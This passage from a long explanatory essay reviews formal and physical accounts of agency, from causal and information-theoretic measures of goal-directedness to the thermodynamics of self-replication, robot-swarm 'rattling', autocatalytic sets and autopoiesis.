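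The mouse can adapt to a change in how the cheese is placed only if it can find out about the change, for instance over many trials. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards, which it can't take into account. They represent how each variable behaves by a second variable, called its mechanism. If altering the mechanism that places the cheese alters the mouse's rule of choice, they draw an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's. Their algorithms use such experiments to work out which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. The result is correct under suitable assumptions, but it also depends on which variables the investigator put in the model.

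A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it does not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Ashby's homeostat passes the test without its designer's help, since it steps to new switch settings when someone reverses a connection.

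A single *E. coli* cell would probably fail this test. If the effects of its motors were reversed, so that turning anticlockwise made it tumble and turning clockwise made it swim, its receptors would make it tumble more when food was increasing, and nothing in the pathway described earlier would correct the mistake. Selection over many generations might correct it. Whether the bacterium is an agent would then depend on whether we count its ancestors as part of the system, so the boundary problem applies to time as well as space.

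### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give a number for how goal-directed a system is, rather than a yes-or-no answer. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is based on how well they can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.

Many policies would earn the same average utility, so the hypothesis needs a way to choose among them. The method takes the most random one, because it assumes nothing about the system beyond how successfully it pursues the goal. It then compares this policy's predictions with those of a uniform guess, and reports the score at the level of success that fits best. For a choice among n actions, the score is the average of

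log₂ [ probability the best-fitting policy gave to the chosen action ÷ (1/n) ]

Suppose that the utility is 1 for a step towards the lamp and 0 for a step away, and that the particle gets it right nine times in ten. The best-fitting policy also gets it right nine times in ten, so each step scores

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A particle that never made a mistake would score one bit per step, and one that moved at random would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero for any variable the system cannot influence. They have tried the measure in small simulated decision problems. The measure depends only on behaviour in the situations observed, so the reflex and the goal would still score the same until those situations included the glass or the swapped motors.

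### Reading beliefs from the machinery

All these methods compare predictions of what a system will do. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead start from complete knowledge of a system's internal workings and ask whether anyone could consistently interpret them as beliefs and choices. They use a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a hidden state that changes over time, signals that partly reveal that state, actions that affect it, and a reward to maximize.

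An interpretation assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, meaning a probability distribution over hidden states. The interpretation is valid only if each input moves the machine to a state whose assigned belief is the one Bayes' rule requires, and the machine's output is always the best action for its current belief.

Their example is a machine whose state is a number m between 0 and 1. It produces output 1 if m is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. We read m as the probability that the hidden state is "1". Suppose that m is 0.5, so the machine produces output 2:

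1. In the model used for the reading, output 2 leaves the hidden state at 1 with probability 0.5, or moves it there from 2 with probability 0.4. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45.
2. The machine now receives input 1, which has probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives (0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.
3. The machine's own rule for this input is that m becomes 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which is also 0.648.

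The agreement holds for every value of m and both inputs, and the outputs match the known best policy for this problem. The reward is part of the interpretation only, and the machine never receives it.

The beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be true, so a machine can pass even if it reasons about a world that doesn't exist. This approach differs from early versions of the free energy principle, which derive a system's model from its actual surroundings. It requires exact Bayesian updating, which no organism is likely to achieve, but it accepts very simple machines. The lamp-following reflex passes if we read "brighter on the left" as certainty that the lamp is on the left, and give a reward for each step towards it.

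*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system only by how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, ignoring its internal workings. The paper pairs the system with an imagined environment that includes a success signal the system can't detect. The system counts as rational for that environment if it maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once.

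Behaviour alone does not separate what a system believes from what it wants. Suppose that only an agent's first success counts towards its goal. The agent has probably just succeeded, in which case it is in place X, but with probability 0.1 it failed and is in place Y. It can't tell which. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring the first success in Y. The agent should choose B, because in X it has already achieved its goal. An observer who sees this choice could instead conclude that the agent is certain it is in Y.

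Their main result is that every system has at least one reading of this kind, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a system's behaviour is uniquely optimal in some imagined environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic system, we can imagine a world in which any departure from its behaviour makes success impossible. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do equally well.

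This changes if the system has limited memory. For example, a driver might have to go straight at one junction and turn at the next, without being able to tell the junctions apart or remember passing one. Always turning fails, and so does always going straight. Turning with probability ½ at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best possible.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues hoped. The theorem shows that consistency with some goal is no evidence of agency. It does not rule out comparing how simply or how well different interpretations predict behaviour, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out this part of Dennett's idea.

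### Does control require a model?

If successful control always required a model of the world, an observer could infer beliefs from success alone. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby seemed to prove this in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their setting, a system is in some state s, a regulator responds with r, and s and r together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

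The best regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If it sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, always producing whichever of the two is more common overall would make outcomes more predictable. Several responses may lead to the same outcome, but using more than one of them is needlessly complicated, so the simplest of the best regulators has exactly one response for each state. Conant and Ashby call this correspondence between states and responses a model.

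The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. A "model" here is only a function from states to responses, and if one response works in every state, that function is constant and contains no information about the system. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, so it never has to infer anything. Finally, the theorem judges a regulator by how predictable the outcome is, even if the outcome is bad, so a heating system that always brought a house to 50 °C would count as perfect.

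In 2021 John Wentworth proved a more substantive version of the good regulator theorem. His regulator has to store its data before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough and it stores no more than it needs, what it stores must amount to a probability distribution over the states of the system. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model", but the result does not apply to a thermostat, which has only one task.

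In 2025, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci published a version of the good regulator theorem for embodied agents. They showed that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. This holds whether the agent regulates its surroundings or its own internal state. It also covers simple artificial-life robots that do well with no apparent model, because the beliefs may be trivial. A device that works without sensing anything might be interpreted as believing only that the world is in one of the states in which the device works. The observer supplies the interpretation, so the theorem does not show that a successful regulator contains a separate part that represents the world.

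### Goals that fit everything

The main difficulty for this approach is that a goal can fit a system's behaviour trivially. If a utility function has the same value whatever happens, every action is equally good, and every system maximizes it perfectly. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng pointed this out around 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives less abstract examples. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could be said to have the goal of doing so. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

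Methods based on prediction easily handle a constant utility. Because it makes all actions equally good, it predicts the particle's steps no better than a coin toss, and loses to "seeks the lamp" by 357 to 1. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives it a score of zero. A constant utility also gives a system no reason to adapt when its actions have new effects, and Kenton and colleagues require agents to adapt in this way.

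A goal written to fit the record is harder to exclude. "Make exactly these ten moves" predicts the particle's record with certainty. But there are 1,024 such goals for ten steps, and if we give each the same weight, the right one starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so it does no better than the coin. MacDermott and colleagues instead exclude such goals by letting the utility depend only on chosen variables, such as the particle's position, that do not include its actions.

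Neither remedy is complete, because a simple goal can have an equally simple opposite. A particle that wants to avoid the lamp but always chooses the worst available step behaves like one that wants to reach the lamp and always chooses the best. If every error rate from 0 to 1 has equal weight, the ten steps have a probability of 1/11 under both hypotheses. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used pairs like this to argue that preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify what an imperfect agent wants. We also have to assume something about its competence, for example that it succeeds more often than it fails.

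### Whether the observer decides

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices that the system itself does not settle. They start from the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, which they divide into four, and argue that each depends on such a choice:

- **Individuality** depends on where we draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on how the person uses it.
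- **The source of an action** depends on which causal variables we include. One choice can reveal an agent in a model where another reveals none.
- **Having a goal** depends on how we separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- **Adaptivity** depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

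Abel and colleagues describe their argument that agency is frame-dependent as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument shows that a claim about agency has to state its assumptions, but not that all assumptions are equally good. Velocity is also relative to a frame, yet observers in different frames agree on how to convert one measurement into another. There is no such conversion for agency yet, but if there were, frame-dependence would not prevent a science of agency.

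The argument about goals also describes a system only by its inputs and outputs. Barandiaran and colleagues derive norms from how a system maintains itself, so they would say the rock has no norm because nothing about the rock depends on its rolling. The fact that a constant reward fits every behaviour does not refute this account of norms, though critics may doubt it for other reasons.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by looking for cases where the measures fail. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random gets the mouse as much cheese as any other strategy. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases do less damage to MacDermott and colleagues' measure than they appear to, because it gives zero when choices can't affect utility. But as Rajcic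 and Søgaard point out, someone still has to decide whether the different routes into the black hole count as different outcomes.

Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can test between any two of these goals, for instance by swapping the cheese for something else yellow, but there is always a finer distinction left to test. A measurement can therefore support one goal only over the alternatives someone thought of.

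Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a goal can be identified by looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that the same goal can be stored in too many ways to be recognizable. But the experiment only supports this conclusion for raw weights. Very different weights can compute the same function, so a classifier that looked at the networks' activity or responses might have succeeded. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating agents in realistic surroundings and watching for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goal is.

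### Looking at internal processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. That is a cost of the view, not an argument that it is false. Their alternative is to ignore goals and ask how a system transforms the signals it receives. They describe three classes:

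- **Class I** has no memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, and the factor does not depend on the input.
- **Class II** has memory, so the output depends on past inputs too, but the rule that combines them stays fixed.
- **Class III** changes its own rule in response to what it has done.

Writing I for the input, R for the response and T for the transformation, and leaving out the noise, a Class III system follows

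R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)]

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t))

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They simulated one example of each class and plotted its output against a regularly oscillating input. A switch that alternated between two settings on a fixed schedule produced two straight lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past current, produced a loop that retraced itself. A memristor with added circuits that adjusted its sensitivity to its recent activity produced a loop that slowly shifted. In another test, they increased the input's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity rose, while the ordinary memristor's settled to a constant.

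Two laboratories could repeat these measurements and agree on the results, which is an advantage over guessing at goals. But the classes are less clear than they look in the plots. Kagan and colleagues put the classic on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although these are usually two names for the same kind of device. Their simulated thermostat is a switch whose output follows its input. An outside signal turns this switch on and off regardless of the input, whereas a real thermostat switches in response to the temperature it measures.

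Whether a system belongs to Class II or Class III also depends on how we describe it. If we count the transformation T as part of the system's state, then G is a fixed rule and the system belongs to Class II. Ashby's difficulty with the term "self-organizing" is the same, and his homeostat illustrates it. The homeostat is in Class III if we describe only its magnets, because the switches change the rule that governs them, but it is in Class II if we include the switches, because one fixed rule then governs both.

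## Explaining organization by the flow of energy

None of these tests explains how matter first becomes organized. Ashby built the homeostat by hand, and Hamon and colleagues used a search program to find their robust Lenia patterns, but nobody built or searched for the first living things. Energy was already flowing through the young Earth as sunlight, heat from below and chemical differences, and some physicists think that such a flow can organize matter without a designer or natural selection.

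### Order in a heated liquid

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Entropy depends on how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's macroscopic description, so an orderly system has less of it than a disorderly one. The Bénard cells described earlier seem to break this law, because a still liquid divides itself into regular rolls. They don't break it, because the liquid is not isolated. Its entropy S changes at the rate

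dS/dt = (entropy flowing in − entropy flowing out) + entropy production

Friction and the spreading of heat inside the liquid produce entropy, and this production is never negative. But the liquid's total entropy, S, can still fall if enough entropy flows out. Heat carries entropy equal to its energy divided by its temperature. Suppose water lies between a lower plate at 294 kelvin and an upper plate at 293. Each joule of heat that passes through brings in 1/294 ≈ 0.003401 joules per kelvin of entropy and takes out 1/293 ≈ 0.003413. The water therefore loses about 0.000012 joules per kelvin of entropy for each joule of heat. This loss allows some order to form and then offsets the entropy that the convection rolls produce.

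The second law permits the rolls but doesn't explain why they form. They form when a small blob of liquid that drifts upwards can keep rising. The blob is warmer and lighter than the liquid around it, so buoyancy pushes it up, but friction slows it and its extra heat leaks away. Buoyancy overcomes both effects once the temperature difference across the layer is large enough. For water five millimetres deep between two plates at room temperature, about one degree is enough, and a layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of that.

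The chemist Ilya Prigogine, who won a Nobel Prize in 1977 for his work on systems far from equilibrium, called patterns such as the convection rolls in a heated liquid *dissipative structures* and argued that they form when a steady state becomes unstable. He had earlier proved that a system close to equilibrium, under fixed outside conditions, settles into the state that produces entropy most slowly. This rule does not extend to the rolls, which carry more heat than still liquid would at the same temperature difference and so produce entropy faster. Predicting which pattern will form still requires solving the equations for the particular system.

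### Irreversibility and heat

The physicist Jeremy England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, looked for a law that would apply to anything that copies itself, whatever it is made of. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, later filled in some details of the derivation, which has four steps:

1. **Compare one change with its reverse.** Let i and j be two microscopic states of a closed container in a bath at temperature T. P(i→j) is the probability that a system in state i will be in state j after a fixed time. Q is the heat released into the bath on the way, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Then

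   P(i→j) / P(j→i) = exp(Q/kT)

   A change that releases 3kT of heat is about 20 times as likely as its reverse.
2. **Sort the states.** Let I be the condition in which the container holds one bacterium and II the condition in which it holds two. England imagines showing every microscopic state to a microbiologist, who counts the healthy cells in it.
3. **Average over the states in each condition.** Let ⟨Q⟩ be the average heat released between I and II, and ΔS the change in entropy inside the container, in units of k. Then

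   ⟨Q⟩/kT + ΔS ≥ ln [ P(I→II) / P(II→I) ]

The harder a change is to undo, the more total entropy it must produce. Suppose each replicator copies itself at rate g, and a copy turns back into the exact materials it came from at rate δ. Over a short time τ, the probabilities of these two events are about gτ and δτ, so the total entropy production per copy is at least ln(g/δ).

On this reading, something that copies itself quickly and rarely falls apart has to dissipate more energy. England's generalized second law includes a probability of reversal, which the balance of flows and production does not. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some researchers still see no need for the law, because the balance already covers open systems.

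England applied the relation to *E. coli*. He needed to estimate the chance that a newly made cell would turn back into food, and he argued that it must be smaller than the chance of all the peptide bonds in the cell's proteins breaking within one 20-minute division. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts about 600 years. He concluded in 2012 that a dividing cell gives off less than three times the minimum possible heat. When he published the argument in a journal as *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013), the figure was about six times, according to MIT News. The figure is sensitive to how one estimates the chance of a cell turning back into food, which is too unlikely to observe.

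England also considered an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. The bound comes to about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. For DNA, which lasts about 30 million years on England's figure, the bound rises to 16, so the same reaction could not drive DNA to copy itself that fast. England connected this with the older idea that RNA came before DNA.

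### Why decay is not copying in reverse

Kolchinsky accepts the relation between heat and irreversibility but argues that it doesn't limit growth and decay rates. His simplest example has a replicator X that forms from a raw material A in two ways. An existing X can help to make another, or A can turn into X by itself. Each reaction also runs backwards:

X + A ⇌ 2X

A ⇌ X

Both reactions turn one A into one X, so they release the same free energy, and thermodynamics then requires that

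copying / uncopying = spontaneous formation / simple decay

where each term is the rate of that process. If copying is 100 times as fast as spontaneous formation, as it should be for a replicator, uncopying must also be 100 times as fast as simple decay. But uncopying needs two X molecules to meet, so its rate grows with the square of their number. There is then no fixed rate of decay per molecule, and the δ in England's formula does not exist.

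Real replicators do decay at steady rates, because they fall apart into something other than their raw materials. RNA usually breaks down by reacting with water, which is not the reverse of copying. England assumed that this breakdown, which takes about four years, is faster than true reversal. But Kolchinsky notes that reversal can take as little as a minute per nucleotide when pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, is plentiful.

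The bound still holds for *E. coli* at the cells' actual death rate, about five in 10,000 per generation. A cell must then produce at least 7.6 units of entropy to divide. England estimates that it produces about 330 billion, and splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, produces about 20. The bound is therefore too loose to explain anything about how bacteria grow.

### Dissipative adaptation

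England's next proposal, in 2015, concerned matter that doesn't copy itself. He argued that a system under a repeated outside push, or *drive*, tends to drift into arrangements that look well suited to absorbing energy from the drive, a process he called *dissipative adaptation*. A system often has to absorb energy to get over a barrier between arrangements. If it then loses that energy as heat, it can't easily go back, so such changes accumulate.

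The mathematics extends the first step of the earlier argument. Suppose that a system starts in state i and can reach a or b. E is the energy of each state, and W is the work the system absorbs from the drive on the way there, which we take to be the same on every path to that state. P* is the probability of the return journey when the drive runs backwards. Then

P(i→a) / P(i→b) = [ P*(a→i) / P*(b→i) ] × exp[(E_b − E_a)/kT] × exp[(W_a − W_b)/kT]

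If a and b have equal energies and equal chances of return, and the system absorbs 5kT of work on the way to a but only 2kT on the way to b, then a is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely. But if the return from a is 20 times less likely than the return from b, this advantage disappears. The equation predicts that absorbing more work makes an outcome more likely only when everything else is equal, which is rarely true in real systems.

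Jordan Horowitz and England tested the idea in 2017 with a simulated mixture of 25 chemicals whose reactions they connected at random. An outside source of energy could drive some of the reactions, but it drove them strongly only at rare combinations of concentrations. Each run began with random concentrations and continued until the mixture settled. Many runs ended near equilibrium, but others ended at the rare combinations where the drive was unusually strong, and this happened more often than it would have if the final concentrations had been picked at random. Unlike the Lenia patterns in the goal search, the mixtures were not rewarded for reaching these combinations. However, Horowitz and England chose an environment that could strongly drive only some mixtures.

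A system can also become stable without absorbing much energy. *Least Rattling Feedback from Strong Time-scale Separation* (2017) examines a regularly kicked rotor mounted on a cart, and finds no simple relation between how much energy the system dissipates and how stable it is. The cart's motion depends on how erratically the rotor pushes it. A rotor that turns regularly can absorb a lot of work while barely disturbing the cart.

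### Low rattling in a robot swarm

*Low rattling* (Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues, 2021) turned this observation into a general prediction. Particles in an unevenly heated liquid gather in the cold places, because they move less there and so take longer to leave. The paper proposed that complicated driven systems likewise gather in configurations where the drive jostles them least erratically.

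To measure the jostling, let q be a list of numbers that describes a configuration, such as the positions and angles of several robots. Start the system at q(0), let it run for a short time t, and record

v = [q(t) − q(0)] / √t

Repeating this for several short times gives a spread of values. C is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The *rattling* R, and the predicted share of time p that the system spends near q in the long run, are

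R(q) = ½ ln det C(q)

p(q) ∝ exp[−γR(q)]

where det is the determinant and γ is a constant close to 1 that depends on the system. With two coordinates that vary independently, each with a variance of 10, the determinant is 100 and R is about 2.3. If both variances are 1, R is zero, and with γ = 1 the system spends ten times as long there. Large movements can also have low rattling if they are regular. Two coordinates with variances of 10 and a correlation of 0.995 have a determinant of only about 1.

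The experiment used "smarticles", small robots made of three 5.2-centimetre links with a motor at each joint. The outer links are arms that don't touch the ground, so a robot on its own cannot move. Chvykov and colleagues put three of them inside a ring, where they could push and pull one another, and made all the arms repeat a pattern every two seconds. Before each ten-minute run, the arms moved randomly for two minutes to scramble the starting positions. The group kept falling into one of several regular "dances", and occasionally left one for another. More than 99% of the probability lay in 0.1% of the possible states, a result Chvykov and colleagues illustrate with simulated data.

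The dances depended on the drive. Two different patterns of arm movement, A and B, produced sets of favoured configurations that hardly overlapped. When the robots switched between A and B at random, the theory predicted that

1/p_AB ∝ 1/p_A + 1/p_B

where p_A, p_B and p_AB are the shares of time a configuration has under A, under B and under the mixture. A configuration with a 10% share under both patterns should therefore be about 50 times as common under the mixture as one with 20% under A and 0.1% under B, although their averages are nearly the same. The experiment confirmed the relation, and only configurations that both patterns favoured survived the mixing. When Chvykov and colleagues made the arm movements less predictable, the favoured configurations gradually lost their advantage.

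The swarm's order thus depends on the regularity of its drive, which people programmed. Tides and daylight are also regular, but the experiment doesn't show what they would select.

### When systems linger in states they leave quickly

*A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states* (2023) points out that the time a system spends in a state depends on how often it enters that state as well as how slowly it leaves. The intuitive idea behind low rattling, that a system spends most of its time in the states it leaves slowly, therefore cannot be true in general. For example, a system that enters one state 100 times an hour and stays for one second each time spends 100 seconds there, but it spends only 20 seconds in a state it enters twice for ten seconds each time.

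*Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses* (Calvert and Randall, 2025) describes a simple system in which the predicted relationship between rattling and rarity can reverse. Two particles move clockwise around a ring of sites, and a particle with y open sites ahead of it jumps at rate αʸ, where α is a positive constant. In a large ring, the correlation between a state's rattling and its rarity is about 0.97 if α is above 1, as the theory predicts, but about −0.97 if α is below 1. When α is below 1, particles slow down when they have more room, so the system is slow to leave states in which they are far apart. But it hardly ever reaches those states, because a particle close behind another soon catches up.

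Their second example is a spin glass, a model of a magnet with random interactions. They varied how much its jump rates depend on the energy of the state it leaves versus the state it enters. This doesn't change the share of time spent in each state, but in large systems at high temperature it abruptly switches the correlation from almost −1 to almost 1. Rattling may therefore predict the same long-run behaviour well or predict the opposite.

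Rattling works for a broad class of systems. Calvert (2026) proved in *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks* that the prediction becomes exact for large networks of states in which each state connects to many others at random. These networks have so many routes between states that the system visits every state about equally often, so the share of time it spends in each state depends only on how long each visit lasts.

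But the same proof weakens the case for adaptation. In these networks, the share of time spent in each state approaches its equilibrium value, even though the system keeps producing entropy. The favoured states would be much the same without the driving forces, so accurate predictions from rattling are not evidence that the drive has shaped the system. The smarticles are better evidence, because their dances changed when the drive was changed.

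Calvert also tested a conjecture, based on simulations by Ray and Boyd, that driven systems on dense networks produce nearly as little entropy as possible. In the largest simulated networks, entropy production exceeded the minimum by only about 10%. But Calvert constructed a case in which the ratio of actual to minimum production grows at least as fast as N/ln N, where N is the number of states. Driven matter therefore doesn't minimize dissipation in general, and the rotor on its cart is a reason not to assume that it maximizes dissipation either.

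### Shaped by the surroundings, but pursuing nothing

A flow of energy can produce structures that last and fit their surroundings without replication or selection. Explaining the first agents requires something like this. The fit can even look like knowledge. A dance that forms under drive A would usually break up under drive B, so its match with drive A might count as semantic information by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure.

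The dances nevertheless fail the tests for pursuit. The arms followed a fixed program and the robots used no sensors to choose their movements, so an experimenter had no cue to falsify. A dance also does not help secure its supply of energy, because the robots' batteries last two or three hours whether the group is dancing or in disorder.

A candle flame has the same limitation. It leans in a draught but does nothing different when about to go out, whereas *E. coli* swims towards its food. The second law allows both, and England's equations do not distinguish them.

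England's argument also relies on an observer to choose the boundary and the scale. He writes that the "self" in self-replication appears only once an observer has decided which microscopic states contain a copy. The microbiologist in his example can already recognize a bacterium, so the theory can't explain what makes the bacterium a single thing. A bacterium makes its own membrane and most of the molecules that keep it running, whereas the smarticles don't make their arms and the heated water doesn't make the plates around it. To explain that difference, researchers study chemical reactions whose products help to make one another.

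## Explaining agents by chemistry that maintains itself

A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Cells depend on thousands of catalysts and make nearly all of them. From 1971 onwards, Kauffman argued that a simple mixture could also make its own catalysts, before there were any genes, if its molecules catalysed one another's formation. In such an *autocatalytic set*, each reaction has a catalyst that belongs to the set or its food, meaning the molecules that the surroundings supply. Together, the reactions can build everything they need from that food.

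Suppose that the food consists of two molecules, a and b, and that there are two reactions:

a + b → ab, catalysed by abb

ab + b → abb, catalysed by ab

Each reaction needs the other, because the first supplies the ab that the second uses as both raw material and catalyst, and the second supplies the abb that catalyses the first. A mixture of only a and b contains neither catalyst, so an uncatalysed reaction has to start the set. Catalysts only speed up reactions that also occur slowly without them, so an a and a b will eventually join unaided. Two ab molecules must form this way, because one turns into abb while the other catalyses the change.

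The set can also die out. Let x be the amount of ab and y the amount of abb, keep the food constant, and suppose that a tenth of each product washes away per unit of time. In suitable units,

dx/dt = y − x² − x/10

dy/dt = x² − y/10

Production and loss balance when x is 1/90 and y is 1/810. The set disappears if both amounts start below these values, and grows until food runs short if both start above them. An uncatalysed supply of ab at a rate above 1/3,600 will carry an empty mixture past the threshold. The mixture lasts only while its reactions replace what it loses. This is the simplest sense in which a system could have a stake in continuing to exist.

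### How much catalysis such a set needs

Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel studied how often a random chemistry contains an autocatalytic set. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012) describes their model, in which molecules are strings of 0s and 1s up to a maximum length. Reactions join two strings or cut one in two, and every molecule has the same small chance of catalysing any reaction. A program starts with all the reactions and repeatedly deletes those that lack a catalyst or a raw material. Any reactions that remain form the largest autocatalytic set.

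*Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016) explains that Kauffman's original argument needed the number of reactions each molecule catalyses to grow exponentially with the maximum molecule length. Hordijk and Steel found that linear growth is enough. According to *Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity* (2013), autocatalytic sets are likely when each molecule catalyses between one and two reactions on average, for maximum lengths up to at least 50. This low level of catalysis is enough because a long molecule can form in many ways, and only one of them needs a catalyst. For example, a string of 50 units can form from two shorter ones in up to 49 ways.

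The sets are already large when they first appear as catalysis increases. *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) reports a search using strings of up to ten units, which allow 2,046 molecules and 16,388 reactions. The search found no sets when molecules catalysed fewer than 1.20 reactions each on average. Just above that level, it found six, with an average of 1,222 reactions. Only about one reaction in seven has a catalyst at that point, so the average set contains roughly half of the catalysed reactions.

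These results show which reactions are possible, not how fast they run, and the two-reaction example shows that a set that exists in theory can still wash away. The best-known real examples use molecules derived from living things. In 2012 Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues mixed fragments of an RNA catalyst found in a bacterium. The fragments assembled into three catalysts, each of which helped the next to assemble.

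### Work and the constraints that direct it

An autocatalytic set has no boundary, and nothing in it responds when it is about to die out. In his 2000 book *Investigations*, Kauffman required more of an autonomous agent, which must reproduce itself and carry out at least one cycle of work. In his hypothetical example, a short strand of DNA copies itself by joining two half-length pieces. The breakdown of a fuel drives the copying, and light then rebuilds the fuel.

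Work requires constraints. Hot gas in the open just spreads out, but in a cylinder it pushes a piston. Building the cylinder also takes work, and *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) sums up this circle as "No Constraints, No Work. No Work, No Constraints." Kauffman's requirement therefore adds an account of where the energy goes. In the heated liquid of the previous section, none of the energy goes into building the plates. In his agent, some of it builds the next copy. This provides a possible norm, because the work can succeed or fail at making that copy.

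The biologists Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio dropped the requirement to reproduce. In 2015 they defined a constraint as something that changes how a process runs but is not changed by that process on the same timescale. One example is an enzyme, a protein that acts as a catalyst. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) gives the example of blood vessels, which direct the flow of oxygen. Over longer periods, constraints wear out and need replacing. A system has *closure of constraints* if each constraint depends on another for its production or repair and also helps produce or repair another.

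A car engine constrains burning fuel but does not build its own cylinders, so, like the candle flame discussed earlier, it lacks closure. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) groups tornadoes and Bénard cells with candles, as systems whose processes form a loop but whose constraints do not necessarily form one.

Closure gives the parts of a system norms, by which they can succeed or fail. A heart's pumping helps maintain the body that maintains the heart, but its thumping noise does not, so a heart fails if it stops pumping but not if it pumps silently. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) regards this mutual dependence as the physical basis of purpose in biology.

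Closure is harder to achieve under a stricter reading of its definition. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* claims that every collectively autocatalytic set has closure of constraints. But in the example with a and b, the constraint ab is used up by the reaction it catalyses, so its amount stays steady only if the other reaction replaces it fast enough. If the claim is right, a mixture of two short molecules in a beaker has closure, and closure is far from enough for agency.

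Some supporters make a much stronger claim. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) quotes earlier work in which Mossio and colleagues call closure a level of causation "operating in addition to physical laws". The definition of closure doesn't require this extra level, and the two equations above already describe everything that ab and abb do to each other.

### A boundary made from within

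Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis adds a boundary. An autopoietic, or self-producing, system makes the parts that carry out its reactions, and some of those parts form a boundary that keeps the reactions together. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes from drifting away, and the enzymes make the membrane's materials. The norm here is that the whole system has to keep producing itself. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) treat staying alive as the most basic norm an organism can have.

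Autopoiesis alone is a crude basis for norms because a system either continues or stops, and the theory does not distinguish doing well from doing badly while it continues. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a system also needs *adaptivity*, the ability to detect that it is heading towards failure and change course. The *E. coli* receptors described earlier do not provide this ability. But Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, points out that the bacterium also responds to the state of its electron transport system, part of the machinery that extracts energy from food, so this response depends on how well its metabolism is running.

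The anthropologist Terrence Deacon looked for the simplest system that would repair itself. His *autogen*, described in *Incomplete Nature* (2011), is a thought experiment that combines an autocatalytic set with a shell like the coat of a virus:

1. The reactions make catalysts and, as a by-product, molecules that assemble into a closed shell.
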